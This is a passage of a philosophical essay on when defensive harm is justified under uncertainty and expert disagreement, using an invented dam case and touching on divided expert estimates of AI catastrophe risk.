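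A supporter of the threshold could say that the defender may only need to be confident that someone is wrongly putting him at risk. When the woman spins a revolver with one bullet in it, the chance that it will fire is about 17% if it has six chambers, but the man she is aiming at is certain that she is wrongly putting his life at risk. This reply works well for the revolver. It does not help much at the dam, because the engineers disagree about how much risk the foreman is imposing on the town, and the ninety estimate that the risk is small.

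A threshold also seems arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how it could be perfectly acceptable to do something with a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly wrong at 28%. Sensible rules such as speed limits also draw a line somewhere, but legislators choose that line, whereas the threshold view implies that there is a correct line that nobody chose.

Tarsney nonetheless defends a threshold, and offers an argument for setting it at 50% in the simplest cases. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. You can't reach her, and you think that keeping a promise matters more than any amount of fun. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, then for any level of outcome, painting is at least as likely as the game to turn out that well or better, and for some levels it is more likely. Decision theorists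 call this stochastic dominance. If the chance is lower than 50%, the game gives you a better chance of a thoroughly enjoyable afternoon with no broken promise, so the argument no longer rules it out.

Tarsney's general rule is that if you have an option that is certainly permissible, you should not choose one that is at least 50% likely to be forbidden. Assuming that the resident has no absolute duty to protect the town, she may certainly leave the foreman alone. Even on the ten engineers' estimate, there is a 50% chance that he is endangering nobody, so the rule would stop her. But a 50% limit seems much too generous for killing, since it would not stop someone only 51% sure that her target was dangerous.

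A probability threshold creates a different problem when a defender has more than one target. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose but not one who is doing it by accident, and you can't tell which they are. Suppose you may shoot someone if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%, and the chance is 8% for each skier. You may shoot either of them, but the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15%. The rule would therefore forbid killing both with a single bullet, yet it would seem to allow two separate shots with the same result.

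Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the limit should apply to each person separately, because each has his own right not to be killed. On that version you may shoot both skiers. Michael Huemer objects that it would then be better to put many people at a risk just under the limit than one person at a risk just over it. With a limit of 10%, you could shoot a hundred people who each had a 9% chance of being innocent, and expect to kill nine innocent people, but you could not shoot one person whose chance was 11%. The objection matters for any danger with many contributors, because a defender could pass the test for each of them in turn.

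Thresholds also ignore important differences in the size of a risk and the severity of the harm. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines a doctor who disregards any risk of killing a patient that is below one in 500,000. Her vaccine has a one in 100 million chance of being deadly, but for fun she stirs in a chemical that turns it bright pink and makes it a hundred times more dangerous. The risk is now one in a million, still below her limit, so by her rule she has no reason to give the patient the clear dose instead of the pink one. Similarly, under a 91% threshold, a defender has no more reason to hesitate when she is 92% sure than when she is 99.9% sure, whether she is about to break someone's arm or kill him.

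Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* raises a problem for people who ignore improbable outcomes. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn disregards anything with less than a 1% chance of happening. Dangerous weather is more likely than that, so she has to consider it. But she could divide it into many possibilities, each with a slightly different wind speed or direction, until every one was below 1%, and then ignore them all. This is a serious problem for her rule. A rule that adds up all the ways of harming an innocent person before applying the limit avoids it, because the total stays the same however she divides the possibilities.

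### Weighing possible wrongs

Lazar's alternative comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when we do not know what will happen. The standard method is to score how good or bad each possible outcome would be, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Lazar keeps two of the ideas behind this method, that we can compare moral reasons, at least roughly, and that a reason should count in proportion to the probability that it applies. If there is a 0.5% chance that the foreman is about to drown the town, the resident's reason to stop him has 0.5% of the weight it would have if the flood were certain, and her reason not to injure a harmless man has 99.5% of its full weight.

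Lazar does not think people should always do whatever leads to the best results. In his weighing, harming an innocent person can count very heavily. Each of us also has a special reason to avoid doing wrong ourselves, so a person cannot justify wronging one man on the ground that it would stop two other people from committing similar wrongs. Lazar would also allow a father to save his son instead of ten strangers, even though saving the ten would do more good. So even if the weighing favoured force, the resident would not necessarily have to use it.

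He admits that it is surprisingly hard to prove that reasons should count in exact proportion to their probability. His main argument is that any verdict we could reach by adjusting the probabilities, we could also reach by adjusting how much the outcomes matter. If the motive for the adjustment is moral, we should make it to the outcomes.

Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, gives an example of such an adjustment. Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. If she had checked the building and thought there was only a 1% chance that anyone was there, she has done something bad. If she had heard a voice and thought the chance was 80%, Lazar argues that the killing itself is a graver wrong, not just that she is more to blame for it. By going ahead at 80%, she treats the man's life as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from clearing the site, compared with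 at most 100 times at 1%. She also leaves his survival more to luck at 80%. On this view, if the dam is sound, a resident who attacked the foreman while accepting the ninety engineers' estimate would wrong him more seriously than one who believed the ten.

### A worked illustration

The following sum is an invented illustration of how such weighing could go, and not Lazar's own. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *N* the number of lives at stake, and *e* the chance that the defensive act would save them. Let *k* be the weight of harming an innocent person, measured against the loss of one life. The act passes only if

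*p* · *e* · *N* ≥ (1 − *p*) · *k*

The left side is the number of lives the act can be expected to save, and the right side is the expected wrong of harming someone who was no threat. Rearranging the inequality shows that *p* must be at least *k* / (*eN* + *k*). The table sets *k* at 10.

| Lives at stake (*N*) | Chance that the act works (*e*) | Lowest *p* that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91% |
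| 1,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0 | Nothing short of certainty |

The top row is Blackstone's ratio again. With a thousand lives at stake and an act that is sure to work, the required probability falls to about 1%. If the act has only one chance in a thousand of working, it goes back up to 91%. If the act cannot work at all, no amount of confidence in the danger will help. (At *p* = 1 both sides are zero, so the sum technically passes, but the defender would then be hurting someone for nothing.)

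The middle row matches the dam, if we again suppose that injuring the foreman has a one-in-twenty chance of ending the project. The resident passes if we use the ten engineers' estimate of 50%, but fails if we use the ninety's estimate of 0.5% or the plain average of all hundred, 5.45%. But a weight of 10 may be too high for a nonfatal injury. The average would also pass if *k* were below about 2.9, and nobody can measure the wrongness of maiming an innocent man that precisely.

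We already had a reason to distrust multiplying probability by lives, and the problem is worse when the stakes are enormous. Someone who fears human extinction would set *N* at eight billion. Even if the act had only one chance in a million of working, the calculation would favor it once the probability of the threat reached about 0.12%.

One possible solution is to cap the value of saving lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which saving any number of lives counts for at most 100 points, while killing an innocent person counts for 1,000 against. Then *p* would have to reach 91% even if eight billion lives were at stake and the act were certain to work, so the resident would not meet the threshold on any engineer's estimate. But near the cap, additional lives hardly count, so saving eight billion people would be worth little more than saving some much smaller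 number, which is hard to believe. Anyone who rejects this needs another way to stop a tiny probability of a vast disaster from justifying any act.

Even with ordinary stakes, the sum omits three things that can reverse its result. First, it compares force only with doing nothing, so it does not test whether force is necessary. If a lawsuit had the same one-in-twenty chance of stopping the dam as attacking the foreman, the resident could not justify the attack even if the sum favored it.

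It also leaves out side effects. Suppose the ten engineers are close to winning a safety review, and an attack on the foreman could make the public stop listening to them. If the attack has a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous dam and a 6% chance of ruining a review that would have stopped it, the attack makes the town less safe. The smaller the chance that an act will work, the more easily such a side effect outweighs it. A one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe can be outweighed by a one in a thousand chance of discrediting the people trying to prevent it.

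Finally, the calculation treats all estimates of *p* alike, however well supported they are. Someone who knows that one of a revolver's six chambers is loaded has very good reason to put the chance of its firing at one in six. An engineer who says 50% may have compared several models, or she may be worried and unable to decide. The difference matters most when the required probability is low, because the resident would then have to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% one. People are poor at this, and the study of college graduates mentioned earlier suggests that a few comparisons with other rare events can change their estimates enormously. No one should injure a person on the basis of an estimate that changes so easily.

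### Why some philosophers want knowledge

A defender who weighs probabilities may use force without believing that there is a threat. Isaacs (2014) is stricter in *Duty and knowledge*. According to Tarsney, he suggests that a person may choose a morally risky option only if she knows that it is not of the forbidden kind. A defender would therefore have to know that her target is liable, not just think it very likely.

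A lottery illustrates the difference between knowledge and high probability. Suppose you have one ticket out of a million. The chance that it has lost is 99.9999%, but most people would say that you don't know it has lost until you see the result. Once you read the winning number in a newspaper, you do know, although newspapers misprint numbers more often than once in a million times. So knowledge takes more than a high enough credence. It also seems to need evidence that is connected in the right way to the fact.

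The same thing happens with statistical evidence about people. Van der Vossen compares two cases in which the person a defender would kill is 90% likely to be an attacker. In the first, she has evidence that a particular man is about to kill innocent people, and van der Vossen allows that she may be justified in killing him. In the second, she faces a hundred people and knows that ninety are about to kill five innocent people and ten are harmless, but not who is who. He thinks it is obvious that she may not kill one of them at random, and concludes that expected value cannot be the only test.

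His comparison is not quite fair, because killing one attacker out of ninety might save nobody, whereas killing a lone attacker would save the victim. But we can fix that by supposing that each of the ninety is about to kill a different victim. It still seems wrong to kill somebody at random. Lazar's principle about risky killing doesn't explain why, since the chance of killing an innocent person is 10% either way.

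Courts face a similar problem, since most people think a jury should not convict a random member of that crowd. The philosophers Sarah Moss and Clayton Littlejohn argue that a court should convict only if it knows the defendant is guilty. Statistics about the crowd don't give it that knowledge, because they don't rule out that this defendant is one of the harmless ten.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher accept that statistical evidence is defective but do not think that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. The statistics would be the same whether or not the accused had done anything. If courts convicted people on that basis, a person's chance of punishment would hardly depend on his own conduct, and he would have less reason to behave well. Similarly, if defenders could rely on statistics, being peaceful would not protect someone in a crowd made up mostly of attackers.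 This explanation fits well with Bolinger's view that people should be able to avoid looking like attackers, and it doesn't require a defender to know of the threat. The crowd case is therefore strong evidence that a high probability is not enough, but weaker evidence that a defender must have knowledge.

### "Don't Know, Don't Kill"

Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, defends a principle that seems to suit the resident. He draws it from the case of Douglas, who is deciding whether to kill a pig for dinner. Douglas has thought hard about whether pigs have a moral status that would make this wrong, and he still doesn't know. He has plenty of other things to eat, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks that if pigs have that status, Douglas is to blame, even though his ignorance is not his fault, because he knew he didn't know whether they had it.

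Under Guerrero's principle, someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. The principle concerns the victim's moral status, not whether he is dangerous, and nobody at the dam doubts that the foreman has moral status. The obvious extension is that a person who knows that she doesn't know whether someone is a threat is to blame for killing him. But the exception would then cover nearly every case, since a defender nearly always believes that something of great moral importance is at stake. The resident, for example, can point to a thousand lives. Because the exception depends on what the agent believes, it would also cover someone whose fear is sincere but badly founded.

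Guerrero also suggests that the principle could apply when a person's credence is between 0.35 and 0.65, though he does not want to introduce precision where he sees no reason for it. The ten engineers' estimate of 50% would be inside that range. The ninety's estimate of 0.5% would be outside it, but only because anyone who accepts that estimate is almost sure that the foreman is harmless and needs no special principle against hurting him.

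His view of the duty to inquire is more useful for defence. He argues that how much a person must investigate depends on what she is about to do. Someone about to demolish a house must find out whether anybody is inside, but a passer-by need not. An ancient slaveholder had to ask whether slavery was wrong, but a man privately listing wrongs for his own amusement did not. Two people can investigate the same question equally thoroughly and only one be at fault, because only that one went on to do something grave. A resident therefore needs much less evidence to write to a newspaper about the dam than to injure the foreman.

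### The empty gun

Requiring knowledge has an awkward consequence in the ordinary case where a villain threatens someone with an empty gun. The victim reasonably believes that the gun is loaded, but he cannot know this, because it isn't. If only knowledge permits force, the victim may not kill the villain, even though all his evidence indicates that he is about to die.

The usual reply is that the victim has an excuse. Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse* begins with the familiar point that ignorance and mistaken belief are often good excuses. If you did not know that someone had added arsenic to the sugar, we should excuse you for putting it in the tea. Objectivists such as McMahan already say that the victim of the empty gun is only excused, so they can accept this reply without changing their view.

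Suppose that half the guns in a town are toys, and a man points one at you and starts to squeeze the trigger. You know that you don't know whether the gun is real. If permissible defence requires knowledge, you must let him shoot, although there is an even chance that you will die. You would have an excuse if you defended yourself, but that doesn't help you decide what to do. Van der Vossen makes the same complaint about excuses in general. His own account requires only that the defender be justified in believing that the target is about to violate someone's rights or has culpably tried to. He accepts that this will make many people uncomfortable, since an innocent man can lose his protection because of somebody else's evidence.

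Perhaps the defender needs to know only a probability. The man facing the revolver knows there is a one in six chance that it will fire, even though he does not know that it will. Moss holds that people can know probabilities as well as facts, which would let a defender act on a known risk. But this reply brings back the threshold problem, because we still have to say how high the known risk must be.

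A weaker reply would require only that the defender know that a threat is likely on her evidence. This would let the victim of the empty gun defend himself, since a threat was likely on his evidence. But it would also let a defender shoot at random into the crowd, because she knows that each person in it is 90% likely to be an attacker. People who wanted to require knowledge did so largely to avoid that result. So this reply needs a further condition, such as evidence about the particular person, and that condition would then mostly explain when defense is permissible.

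Lazar has a more basic objection to requiring knowledge. In a talk on *In Dubious Battle*, he observed that it is often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to know whether the conditions for permissible killing are satisfied. Soldiers seldom know enough about the people they shoot at, so if we insisted on knowledge in war, hardly anyone could permissibly fight, even in a just cause. Some people would welcome that conclusion, but it counts heavily against a theory that was supposed to explain when defence is allowed.

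### Could anyone know that the dam will burst?

None of the hundred engineers claims to know that the dam will burst. The ten think it is as likely to hold as not, so a resident who shares their view does not believe the dam will burst, let alone know it. If a defender must know of the threat, this resident may not injure the foreman. She might claim to know that there is a serious risk, but the ninety deny this.

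Most experts who worry about AI are in a similar position. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks it probably won't happen. Even 70%, the highest individual estimate mentioned earlier, is well short of 91%. Requiring knowledge, or something near it, would therefore forbid force whichever of their estimates we accept. Only the calculation that combines lives and probabilities leaves room to argue for force, because it lets the size of the disaster make up for doubt about whether it will happen.

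Suppose, however, that one of the ten engineers becomes convinced that the dam will burst, and she is right. She studied the rock carefully and had good reasons, but it still seems doubtful that she knew. Ninety people with the same training looked at the same measurements and came to the opposite conclusion, so this method is not reliable in this case. If she had misread the rock, she would probably have felt just as sure, so from her position getting it right looks partly like luck.

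She could answer that it was not luck, because she noticed something in the measurements that her colleagues missed. If so, her reasoning was better than theirs, and their disagreement was misleading evidence. But even misleading evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose a man reads, correctly, that his train leaves at nine. Three members of the station staff then mistakenly tell him that it now leaves at ten. He ignores them, and the train leaves at nine. He was right, but it would be odd to say that he knew, since he had no good answer to what they told him. Philosophers call what the staff told him a defeater, because it takes away the justification he would otherwise have had.

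The engineer can show her colleagues the feature she noticed and see whether they can explain it. If they can't, or if they begin to change their minds, she may come to know what she previously only believed. If they have looked at it and remain unconvinced, she needs a reason to trust her own judgement over theirs that doesn't just repeat her argument about the rock. How much less confident she ought to become is a separate question, since she could reasonably remain 80% sure that the dam will burst and still not know it.

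Knowing whether the threat exists is even harder for the resident, who cannot judge the rock herself. She believes the ten because she finds them more careful, more honest, or simply more frightening. Even if they turn out to be right, she had no good way to tell that she should trust them. Her neighbour believes the ninety on similar grounds and feels just as well informed.

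## Should a defender become less sure when equally qualified people disagree?

The engineers' disagreement may prevent any of them from knowing whether the dam will burst, but anyone deciding whether to use force still needs some credence that it will. Philosophers usually use much smaller examples to study how disagreement should change a credence. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One works out in his head that each share is $43, and another that it is $45. Both are highly confident, and equally so. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than usual. Christensen thinks the first diner should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until he finds the two answers about equally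 likely.

The two diners are epistemic peers, meaning that they are about equally well informed and equally able to judge the question. Conciliationism is the view that a person should become less confident on learning that a peer disagrees. The steadfast view is that she may sometimes keep her confidence.

### The case for moving

Christensen's argument for conciliationism can be set out like this:

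1. Before comparing answers, each diner had good reason to think that, if they disagreed, the other was as likely as he was to be right.
2. The reasoning that produced $43 cannot show that the other diner made the mistake, because the disagreement has put that reasoning in doubt.
3. Nothing else suggests that one of them is more likely to be wrong tonight.
4. So each should think that the mistake may just as easily be his own, and move towards the other's answer.

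The second premise is known as independence. Without it, anyone could dismiss any disagreement by saying, "The answer is $43, she got $45, so she is wrong." It applies even when you start out very confident. Suppose your friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and you must add three numbers printed on it to see whether it has won. You add them in your head and conclude that it has lost, but she adds them and says that it has won. Before adding, you were 99.9999% sure that the ticket had lost. If she is not joking, you should now be much less sure, because you are as likely as she is to have added wrongly.

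Independence still allows a person to dismiss some answers. If the friend at the restaurant says that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first diner can ignore her. Christensen explains that checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has evidently not checked.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, a strong form of conciliationism on which a peer's judgement counts for as much as your own. His main argument assumes the opposite and derives something absurd:

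1. Suppose you may be 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree with a peer.
2. You and the peer judge a long series of horse races without ever learning who won.
3. You would end up extremely confident that you had been right in about 70% of your disagreements, and so that you were the better judge.
4. But comparing your verdicts with hers cannot show that you are the better judge, so the supposition is false.

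Richard Feldman similarly thinks that when equally careful people review the same information and reach opposite conclusions, neither view is privileged and both sides should suspend judgement.

### The case for standing firm

Thomas Kelly's original argument for the steadfast view, which Elga calls the right-reasons view, begins from the evidence:

1. What it is reasonable to believe depends on what the evidence supports.
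2. If two peers draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, at most one of them has judged correctly what it supports.
3. Learning that they disagree does not erase this difference between them.
4. So the one who judged correctly may keep her view, and the other should change his.

Elga replies that even if you did judge better than your friend, comparing your conclusions gives you no evidence of that. This is much like the complaint that objectivism gives a defender a permission she cannot use. Each of the ten alarmed engineers can read Kelly's argument and conclude that she judged the rock correctly, and so can each of the ninety who are not alarmed.

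Kelly (2010) later defends a less extreme position, the Total Evidence View, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. On this view, a peer's opinion and the original measurements are both evidence, and how far to move depends on all of it together. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, reports Kelly's objection that the rival view makes rationality too easy to achieve. Suppose the measurements support a 1% chance that the dam will burst, but two careless engineers put it at 40% and 60%. If they split the difference, they both arrive at 50%, and it is hard to believe that talking to each other has made this estimate reasonable. A conciliationist can answer that the engineers misread the measurements, and that splitting the difference was never meant to correct that mistake. The answer seems fair, but anyone who gives it accepts that conciliating with peers does not guarantee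 a reasonable belief.

Kelly also doubts that there is always exactly one reasonable response to a body of evidence. If one person is 70% confident and another slightly less, both may be reasonable, and it is unclear why either should change their confidence. Christensen thinks this view fails when something important depends on the answer. In his example, two doctors examine the same patient and discuss the case thoroughly. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment, and the other is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for a different treatment. It would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that the evidence supports both opinions equally and then order the painful treatment because that opinion is his own. He must either think that his colleague has weighed the evidence badly or become less confident. A defender who plans to injure somebody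 faces the same choice.

### Does conciliationism defeat itself?

Philosophers who have studied disagreement for years disagree about conciliationism itself. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, turns this into an argument against it:

1. If acknowledged peers recognise that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend belief in it.
2. Acknowledged peers recognise that they disagree about conciliationism.
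3. So they should suspend belief in conciliationism.

Dixon accepts that this does not show conciliationism to be false. But he thinks the problem is almost certainly permanent, because any defence of the view will rely on premises that some peers reject. Elga, for instance, has argued that any fundamental rule for forming beliefs must exempt itself. Several philosophers, including other conciliationists, dispute his argument, so by conciliationism's own standard nobody may rely on it. Another proposal is that a philosopher could keep defending the theory without believing it, as a scientist may pursue an unproven hypothesis, but Dixon answers that peers dispute this too. He concludes that we should disbelieve a theory if we can almost certainly never be justified in believing it.

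That last step seems too strong. If disagreement among peers prevents us from believing conciliationism, it should also prevent us from believing that conciliationism is false, since peers dispute that too.

Independence rules out replying to Dixon that anyone who rejects the arguments for conciliationism must have a blind spot about this subject, and so is not a peer on it. That would mean judging the dissenters by the arguments they dispute. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* does grant that there is something right in the reply.

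Justin replies that Dixon's argument depends on treating belief as all or nothing. If peers instead average their credences, disagreement lowers confidence without always destroying belief. For example, if eight philosophers were 80% confident in conciliationism and two were 10% confident, the average would be 66%, and all ten could then think it more likely true than not. Dixon anticipated this reply and regards such favourable cases as unlikely exceptions. Justin shows that conciliationism can survive disagreement in principle. Whether it survives the actual disagreement depends on how many philosophers accept it, and Justin himself says it has received largely negative attention.

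Christensen accepts the awkward result. He told the website 3:16 AM that he is much less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, though he suspects he is still a bit more confident than the view allows.

None of this justifies ignoring the ninety engineers. Someone only half convinced of conciliationism still has a reason to move partway toward their opinion. Even on Kelly's later view, what the ninety think is evidence.

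### Combining a hundred estimates

The restaurant case involves two people and two answers, but with a hundred engineers we need a rule for combining their estimates. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that the most obvious readings of equal weight conflict with standard probability theory. Suppose an engineer gives a 10% chance to a collapse caused by the rock, 10% to a collapse caused by the concrete and 80% to no collapse. A colleague who is her peer only on questions about rock gives the rock collapse 30%. If she averages the two figures and moves to 20%, her probabilities add up to 110%. She has to lower at least one of the others, but averaging doesn't determine which. One repair is to make the smallest changes to her other probabilities that bring the total back to 100%.

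We can avoid that difficulty at the dam by asking only whether it will burst. Two common rules then give very different answers.

| Rule | Pooled chance of a burst | Expected deaths among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | 5.45% | 55 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.85% | 8 |

Taking the arithmetic mean of the hundred estimates makes sense if one of the engineers has the right figure and each is equally likely to be that one. The highest estimates dominate the mean, with the ten alarmed engineers contributing 5 of the 5.45 percentage points. If the other ninety did more work and cut their estimate from 0.5% to one in a million, the mean would fall only to 5%.

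The second rule converts each estimate to odds, multiplies all hundred together, and takes the hundredth root. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 0.5% chance is odds of 1 to 199, so the result is odds of about 1 to 117, or 0.85%. The rule treats each estimate as a measure of how strongly the evidence points one way, and averages those strengths as ratios. If the ninety lowered their estimates from 0.5% to one in a million, the pooled figure would fall to about one in 250,000. The rule's weakness is that a single engineer who put the chance at exactly zero would bring the pooled figure to zero.

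The geometric rule also handles new evidence better, because it gives the same result whether the estimates are pooled before or after updating. Suppose everyone sees a test result that is three times as likely if the dam is going to burst as it is if it isn't. The geometric rule gives 2.5% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 14.7% if the estimates are pooled first and 8.8% if they are updated first. This is a good reason to prefer the geometric rule, but not a decisive one, since someone who fears missing a real danger may want the highest estimates to count for more.

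Both figures are far below the alarmed minority's 50%. On the illustrative weighing of lives and wrongs used earlier, injuring the foreman required a probability of about 17%. One of the ten could insist that her own judgement deserves extra weight, but to reach 17% under the arithmetic rule she would have to count it as equal to the judgements of about 35 colleagues. Under the geometric rule she would have to count it as equal to almost 200, although the profession has only 100 members.

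Conciliation also requires the ninety to revise their estimates. An engineer who moves from 0.5% to 5.45% now thinks a burst is about eleven times as likely, and few regulators would knowingly approve a dam with even a 0.85% chance of bursting. The same estimates that count against the resident's attack are a strong argument for stopping work until somebody investigates further.

### Witnesses who are not independent

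Both rules assume that the engineers are reading the same evidence. If two engineers each began at 50% and reached 80% after independent tests, their combined evidence would support 94%, but either average would leave them at 80%.

The number of engineers on each side matters only to the extent that they judge independently. Elga says that if 99 people you count as peers independently reach a different answer to an arithmetic problem, you should become extremely confident that they are right. Suppose, to simplify, that the engineers vote on whether the dam is dangerous, that each has a 60% chance of being right, and that they judge independently. If we start with no view either way, then after a vote of ninety to ten the majority is more than a hundred trillion times as likely to be right as the minority.

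If the ninety all took their answer from three senior colleagues, and the ten took theirs from two, there are really only five opinions, and the odds in favour of the majority fall to 3 to 2. Most professions are somewhere between these extremes, because experts attend the same universities, use the same computer models and read one another's papers. The resident should therefore ask how each group came to agree.

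### Judging who is a peer

Christensen's diners know they are peers because they have a long record of checked answers. Engineers could have a similar record if someone had compared their forecasts about many dams with what happened. Without one, people have to rely on training, care and intelligence, which are only rough signs of who is likely to be right.

Elga counts someone as your peer if, setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question, you would expect them to be right as often as you when you disagree. He thinks opponents in real controversies seldom count each other as peers. For example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she does not expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann tries to set aside all of these questions,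 too little of her outlook remains for her to judge Beth, and Elga says his theory then gives no definite verdict.

This lets Elga avoid the conclusion that we should suspend judgement on everything controversial. The drawback is that people will mostly defer to those who already agree with them. He denies that he is telling anyone to stop listening, and he thinks his view still requires more deference than most people show. But a theory that does not apply to the deepest disagreements does not protect someone like the foreman, whose safety depends on whether other people doubt themselves.

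The philosopher David Enoch argues that we may trust people less simply because they disagree with us. In his view, we can only reason from our own beliefs, so when we discover a disagreement, we may lower our trust in ourselves a little and our trust in the other person rather more. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice, since we can treat it as a sign that we may be wrong or as the other person's mistake, but not both.

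An engineer who trusts a colleague less for disagreeing about the rock will take the colleague's next objection less seriously, and will soon think the colleague is usually wrong. This is Elga's horse-racing problem again, and it can happen even if nobody has checked any of the answers. A confirmed past error is a much better reason to trust a person less.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

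The resident has to decide which of the engineers to trust, because she is not their peer and cannot split the difference with them as a diner could. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to make this decision.

- She can listen to the experts argue. Even if she cannot follow the geology, she may notice that one side answers objections and the other avoids them, although a glib speaker can win a debate he ought to lose.
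- She can count how many other experts agree with each side, allowing for those who merely follow a leader.
- She can look at what qualified people say about the experts' competence, including their degrees and professional standing.
- She can ask about interests and biases. The company might employ most of the ninety, or some of the ten might be selling a rival design.
- She can check their track records. A novice cannot check an astronomer's calculations, but she can look up on the predicted day to see whether there is an eclipse.

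The last test is probably the best, since an expert cannot easily fake a long record of public predictions that came true. For the resident, the second and third tests favour the ninety unless she finds that they all relied on one bad model, or that the company has been paying them. Either finding would give her a good reason to trust them less, one she could show to a court or a newspaper.

### Are the two sides of the AI dispute peers?

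In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median estimates were about 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Averaging the two gives 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%. Many people on each side would reject both answers because they do not think the other side deserves equal weight.

People who worry about an AI disaster discount the sceptics because most AI researchers have barely studied the question and because superforecasters' skill may not extend to an unprecedented event. Sceptics answer that people who expect disaster are the ones who choose to study it, so agreement among specialists is weak evidence. They can add that a clever person may become attached to an untested argument and never find out that it is wrong.

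Independence rules out some of these complaints. A worried researcher cannot dismiss a sceptic for failing to see how dangerous AI is, and a sceptic cannot dismiss a worried researcher for believing in science fiction, because both complaints assume an answer about AI. Sceptics can still point to selection, and the worried can still point to lack of study. Those complaints are real, but they give each side some reason to discount the other, and nobody has measured how much either should count.

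Goldman's tests do not settle the question for an outsider either, because the number of experts on each side depends on who counts as an expert, and neither side has a track record of predicting catastrophe. But people can score forecasts of how fast AI will improve. A group whose forecasts were consistently better would deserve some extra trust about the pace of progress, and a smaller amount of extra trust about whether progress will end in disaster.

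So the two sides may not be peers in the way that the diners are, but neither has shown that it is the better judge. Each tends to find the other's figure absurd, which may feel like a reason to ignore it. Elga considers a version of the restaurant case in which one diner says $28, the other says $280, and each finds the other's answer insane. If they had a long history of such exchanges and each had been wrong about half the time, neither could treat the strength of his reaction as evidence that he was right. The worried and the sceptical have no such history to show whether their reactions are reliable.

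## Can disagreement take away the permission to harm while the belief stays justified?

One of the ten alarmed engineers has kept studying the rock, has weighed her colleagues' reasons, and is now 80% sure that the dam will burst. If the steadfast view is right, she may reasonably keep that confidence. She could still be wrong to injure the foreman, because a belief can be reasonable to hold without being good enough to justify harming someone. Similarly, a judge who knows of a confession that the rules of evidence exclude may be certain that the defendant is guilty, but she must not convict him if the remaining evidence is too weak.

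There are three arguments that disagreement among qualified people has a similar effect on defensive force. They are based on caution, on what the engineer could justify to the foreman, and on who else would gain the same permission.

### Caution

Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends the principle that you should refrain from an act if you know that refraining would not be wrong, and you should either believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or suspend judgement about whether it is. He imagines people throwing things onto a bonfire when someone delivers a closed crate marked "living organisms", which might hold cacti or a child. They must not burn it until they have looked inside, even if it contains only diseased cacti.

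At the dam, the argument goes as follows:

1. If the foreman is endangering nobody, injuring him is a serious moral wrong.
2. Because qualified engineers dispute the danger, the engineer should at least suspend judgement about whether he is endangering anybody.
3. She knows that it would not be wrong to leave him alone.
4. So she should leave him alone.

The steadfast view threatens the second premise. Matheson supports that premise with conciliationism, and concedes that if conciliationism were false, his principle would not have the applications he claims for it. The principle is also fairly lenient. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, a later paper on the same principle, allows an act that is 89% likely to be permissible. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one would still narrowly rule out that act.

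But the premise holds for most other people at the dam. The other nine alarmed engineers put the chance of a burst at 50%, so they should suspend judgement about the foreman even if nobody disagrees with them. The resident is a layperson, and the later paper argues that a layperson who knows that experts have a clear dominant view is justified in adopting it. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, similarly counts a division of opinion as substantial only if it is roughly between 40–60 and 60–40. If nineteen of your friends agree with you about a restaurant bill and one does not, the one who disagrees has probably made a mistake. The engineers' split of ninety to ten is outside that range, so the resident should believe that the foreman is very probably harmless.

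On the steadfast view, the convinced engineer can still be justified in believing that the dam will burst. But to justify injuring the foreman, she also needs to believe that he is liable, that no milder measure would do, and that the injury would stop the project. Cosker-Rowland discusses a principle on which an act is impermissible if the agent is not justified in believing that it is permissible. In the example, Penny, a police officer at a shooting range, is not justified in believing that no cleaner is moving around behind the targets, so it seems that she may not fire. Similarly, an engineer who has assessed the rock perfectly may know too little about how a company responds to an attack on its foreman to be justified in believing that injuring him would stop the project.

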